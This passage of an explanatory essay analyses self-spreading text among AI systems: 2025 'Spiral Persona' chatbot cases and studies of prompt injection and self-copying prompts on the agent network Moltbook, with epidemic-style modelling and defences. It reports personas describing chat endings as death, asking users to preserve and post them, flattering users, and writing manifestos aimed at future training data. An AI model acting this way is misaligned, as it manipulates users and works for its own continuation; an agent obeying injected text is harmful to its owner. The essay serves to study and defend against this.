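Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas" because they wrote repeatedly about spirals, along with recursion and consciousness. They typically claimed to be self-aware. Users said they had "awakened" the personas, and often came to see them as friends or romantic partners. Most cases began with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

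The users posted several kinds of text:

- **Seeds** were short prompts meant to bring out this sort of persona in anybody's chat. Lopez tried a few on a later model, and about half of the attempts worked.
- **Spores** were longer records of one particular persona, which let a user restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Most users kept them for themselves, but some posted them widely.
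- **Manifestos** described the persona's existence and beliefs. Many openly aimed to get into the training data of future models.

A seed, a fixed text that the user copies, partly solves the problem of passing on a conversation. The next person's chatbot uses it to produce a new conversation that responds to that person, so the persuasion can suit each reader without any change to the text.

People seem to have helped mainly out of sympathy. The personas often described the end of a chat as like death, so a user who believed them had a strong reason to save and spread the text. One commenter on the essay compared this to humanitarian aid. Lopez replied that altruism was only part of the reason, and that the chatbots had also encouraged users to feel important for being among the first to join a new era. Both explanations are plausible, but like VanArsdale's for luck letters, they come mostly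 from reading the texts, not from systematic interviews.

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. Even a critical response, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), says that nobody else had studied the subject in such depth. In the comments, Lopez guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands of cases in all. By the essay's figure, 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so 20,000 cases would be about one in 9,500 users.

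The sample can't confirm that guess. It leaves out people who never posted, and Lopez had searched only some of the relevant forums. It also leaves out everyone who saw a seed and ignored it, so there is no way to calculate a compliance rate. Calculating a reproduction number would require knowing how many new users each seed brought in, which nobody has traced.

The seeds may not have caused most of the cases. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on March 27. That timing fits an update, which reaches every user at once, better than a new seed, which has to spread from person to person. Lopez also thought that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases, and noticed that some users were upset to find their supposed discoveries in other people's posts. This looks more like attraction than copying.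 The same model kept producing similar texts in conversations with people who had similar interests.

It is harder to judge whether the chatbots intended any of this. Lopez thought many cases looked like the deliberate work of an agent, but considered it most likely that the behavior had mostly emerged without malice. A chatbot's request for help surviving is weak evidence of a wish to survive, because a model can write one for any fictional character.

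The way the cases were found also exaggerates how often chatbots made such requests. Suppose chatbots write a million mystical texts, and one in 1,000 includes a request for the user to post it. If users post only when asked, anyone who looks on Reddit will find 1,000 texts, all with that request, while the other 999,000 stay in private chats. One commenter described a similar process in November 2022, before ChatGPT's users had posted anything of the kind.

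Critics also disputed the word "parasitic", which Lopez reserved for personas that harmed their users. One commenter objected that the essay gave no data for its claim that most cases were "clearly" parasitic, and the passage now says they "seem parasitic in nature to me." Others thought the users steered the conversations and the chatbots mostly reflected the users' ideas back. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, observed that the language of parasitism had so far been mainly descriptive and asked what it predicts.

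The number of new posts fell in August 2025, after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on August 7. A company can replace a chatbot for all of its users at once, while no postmaster could have changed the readers of luck letters overnight. The company may still have to deal with the people who carried the texts. Many of them mourned GPT-4o and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI brought it back within days.

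## Text that spreads from one AI agent to another

The ILOVEYOU worm needed a person to open an attachment before its code could send copies. An AI agent reads messages while working for its owner, and if it follows an instruction that someone has put in one of them, it can also write and send the copies. The compliance rate is then the share of agents that follow the instruction.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI reads. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that the security researcher Simon Willison sees the greatest danger in agents that can access private data, read text from strangers and send messages out. Self-propagating text needs only the last two abilities, because it enters an agent through what the agent reads and spreads through the messages it sends. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reports that researchers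 have shown since 2024 that prompts can copy themselves between agents in test systems. Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### How agents used Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site modeled on Reddit. AI agents could post, comment and vote, and people were only supposed to watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model access to its owner's computer. These agents also worked as personal assistants or programmers.

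*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes the agents' usual routine. An agent became active at intervals of at least four hours, browsed the site, posted or commented if its settings led it to, and became inactive again. Its owner had written a file describing its personality. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers told their agents to fetch the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested them and upvote any they liked. A text could therefore spread if agents found it in the feed and reposted it for others to find.

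Moltbook soon had 1.5 million registered agents. Only about 17,000 people owned them, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by Wiz, a cloud security firm that found the site's database open to anyone. That is an average of 88 agents each, though a few owners could account for most of them. A Wiz researcher told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes. If one person had done so, the other owners would have had an average of about 29 each.

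Wiz also found that people could post while posing as agents, and that until February 1 anyone could rewrite existing posts. A copied text under an agent's name is therefore weak evidence that an agent copied it.

### Telling agents from people

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, so Li took the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their average. Gaps of three, four, four and five hours give a ratio of 0.18. Gaps of one, one, one and 13 hours have the same average but a ratio of 1.3.

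Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% had a ratio below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 54.8% had a ratio above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence.

The first figure is probably too low. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only half the time, at random, has a long-run ratio of √(1 − 0.5) = 0.71, which puts it in the uncertain middle group even though nobody has interfered with it. By the same formula, an agent's ratio falls below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wakings.

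Li used a 44-hour shutdown of the site as a check. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also writes that the agents on timers resumed posting before people did, which contradicts this explanation and makes the check less convincing.

### Thousands of copies, few copiers

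*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined about 129,000 posts and comments from Moltbook's first three and a half days. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of them, and seven texts accounted for 16.1%. Close paraphrases were rare. Researchers who passed texts through chains of language models found the opposite pattern, which suggests that scripts did much of the copying on Moltbook.

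If a text spreads by its own wording, it should turn up under new names as the agents that read it post it again. If a spammer is spreading it, it keeps appearing under the same few names. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, analyzed 228,684 posts from the first 17 days and found two large campaigns of the second kind. Their findings and Li's account for some of the most repeated material on the site:

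| What appeared | How much of it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma" | 5,295 posts, 4,999 of them in one minute | Two accounts, probably run by one person |
| Posts with hidden requests for votes and followers | 1,884 posts in one day | The same two accounts |
| Comments by the four busiest commenters | 131,399, about a third of all comments | Probably one person, judging by their timing |
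| The phrase "my human" | 17.2% of content before the shutdown | A suggestion in the site's own instructions |

The phrase "my human", which agents used for their owners, could easily mislead someone tracing a lineage. As in Sperber's objection, thousands of agents could use it without copying it from one another, because the site had given them all the same instructions.

Agents that run on similar models may also write alike without copying each other. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes Moltbook's apparent culture as mostly isolated or weakly connected posts in a common style. Such attraction would produce that pattern, and may also explain the similarities among the chatbot personas' texts that users posted in 2025.

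Li also looked for the first posts on six themes that had made the news, including a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity. None came from an account with clearly regular timing. About 91% of the material on these themes was in new posts rather than replies, which Li takes as a sign that people were broadcasting it. That inference is weaker, because an agent could also have copied a text from the feed into a new post.

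### Hidden instructions

Li repeats an early estimate that 2.6% of Moltbook's content contained prompt injections. The estimate comes from *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam of the Simula research institute in Norway, who found them in 506 of 19,802 posts from January 28 to 31.

The percentage depends heavily on which posts the researchers collected. The table's 1,884 posts with hidden requests all date from January 31, so one person may have posted more than three times as many such posts in a day as Riegler and Gautam found in their whole sample.

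The reprinted example included requests to upvote the post and follow an account, but no request to copy the post. An upvote might show a post to more agents, but it doesn't create a second post.

Riegler and Gautam call such manipulation effective, but they counted attempts and did not measure how many agents obeyed. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler later stressed that people, and not just other bots, were manipulating the bots.

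*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether Moltbook posts replicated. The researchers searched posts up to March 18 for instructions for agents to copy a text or overwrite their own files. They found about 2,000 such posts by about 400 authors, but each group of similar posts came from only one or a few accounts, so the text did not seem to have spread from one agent to another.

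This is good evidence that no such text became common on the site. It can't rule out that some agents obeyed a post in ways that left no public trace, such as changing a file on their owner's computer.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small imitation of Moltbook. Texts that had spread between agents through direct messages failed to spread there. The agents were more suspicious of posts on a social network than of direct messages, and unrelated posts distracted them. When an agent did repeat one of the texts, the agent diluted the message so much that the next one didn't pass it on.

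Strong emotion doesn't seem to have made up for this. In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) studied almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts and found that negative ones drew many more replies than others. But most of those replies were neutral, and negativity showed little sign of spreading from day to day. Among humans, by contrast, anger was one of the strongest predictors of which newspaper articles people emailed to each other.

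Moltbook has continued to grow. In early February it began requiring agents to solve a disguised arithmetic problem when they posted or commented, though a person could solve it too. The four busiest commenters' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. The October revision of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook had already claimed more than 2.8 million registered agents on its home page, so many evidently never posted.

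### What changes when the host is an AI agent

Someone who obeyed the Death-Lottery letter had to make 20 copies and buy 20 stamps. An agent that sends 20 emails uses a little computing time, which its owner pays for and may not notice. A high copy quota therefore deters agents less than it deterred people.

Boredom also does less to slow the spread among agents than among people, because an agent that keeps no record of earlier messages may treat the tenth copy like the first. An agent with a memory could learn to resist the message if it stored the right lesson from earlier copies.

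Generations can also be much shorter. Holtz found that the typical Moltbook post that drew comments got its first one within 24 seconds. That figure reflects the quickest of thousands of agents and isn't the generation time. If 1,000 agents each check the site every four hours at random moments, one checks it about every 14 seconds, but an agent takes two hours on average to see a new post.

An agent that handles email as it arrives doesn't have this delay. If each generation took two minutes, the 18 months in VanArsdale's example of the improved luck letter would become a little over two and a half hours.

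The fourth difference is that many agents run on the same model and share its weaknesses. People vary, so a luck letter that persuades 5% of recipients in one town will probably persuade a few percent in the next.

The average compliance rate across models may not show whether a text will cause a serious outbreak in a particular company or fail to spread there at all. Suppose that 20 models are equally common, and that a text works every time on one of them and never on the others. The average compliance rate is 5%. If each complying agent sends 20 copies to agents chosen at random, one recipient complies on average, so the reproduction number is 1. But the reproduction number is 20 in a company where every agent runs on the vulnerable model, and zero in a company that uses only other models.

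### Training and central updates

AI companies train their models to ignore instructions from strangers, but nobody could train the public to throw away luck letters. This training works better for some models than others. In one set of tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never passed a text on, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

When the researchers added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions, the agent became almost completely immune to them. Corrections of the Good Times hoax were also meant to immunize people, but each one had to reach its readers separately and persuade them.

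A provider can put such a warning, or a better model, into all its agents at once, whereas Microsoft's Outlook update after ILOVEYOU protected only the people who installed it. A provider could also limit how many messages an agent sends, much as WhatsApp limited forwarding.

The uniformity that lets a text spread quickly therefore also makes it easier to stop. Suppose a text has a reproduction number of 2 and 60% of copies go to agents from one company. If all agents are equally susceptible at first and that company then makes its own agents immune, the reproduction number falls to 0.8 and the text dies out, even if the other companies do nothing.

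A company has to notice the problem before it can send out a central update. With a reproduction number of 2 and two minutes per generation, a text that starts with one agent reaches about a million new agents in the 20th generation, after 40 minutes. In 2000 the FBI's infrastructure center took more than five hours to post an alert after it first heard about ILOVEYOU. A central update would be of little use against text that spreads this fast unless detection were automatic.

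### Personal agents with access to email

Most owners of the agents on Moltbook were enthusiasts who had set up the software themselves. By late 2026, large companies were selling agents to the general public. OpenAI introduced its agents, called Dots, on September 29. They work with the office messaging services Slack and Microsoft Teams, and OpenAI planned to add text messaging, according to *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026). Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can both access a user's email, logins and calendar, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026).

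On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects.

These agents are also more alike than Moltbook's. At launch, every Dot ran on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and had its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). A weakness in that model could affect all of them, but OpenAI could also fix them all without anyone having to install anything.

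The number of people with agents matters because a text carried by agents stops at any inbox that only a person reads, unless that person forwards it. The reproduction number is therefore

contacts per agent × share of contacts with an agent that reads their email × compliance rate

Suppose an agent can write to 300 contacts and 5% of the agents that receive the text comply. If one contact in 100 has an agent, the reproduction number is 300 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.15, and the text soon disappears. If one in five has an agent, the number is 3. The text begins to spread once more than one contact in 15 has an agent, even if its wording stays the same.

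The 5% is only an illustration, taken from VanArsdale's luck letter. The Moltbook studies don't provide a better figure, because agents may treat an email from their owner's friend differently from a stranger's post. Compliance would fall if an agent had to ask its owner before writing to 300 people, because the text would then have to persuade the owner as well as the agent.
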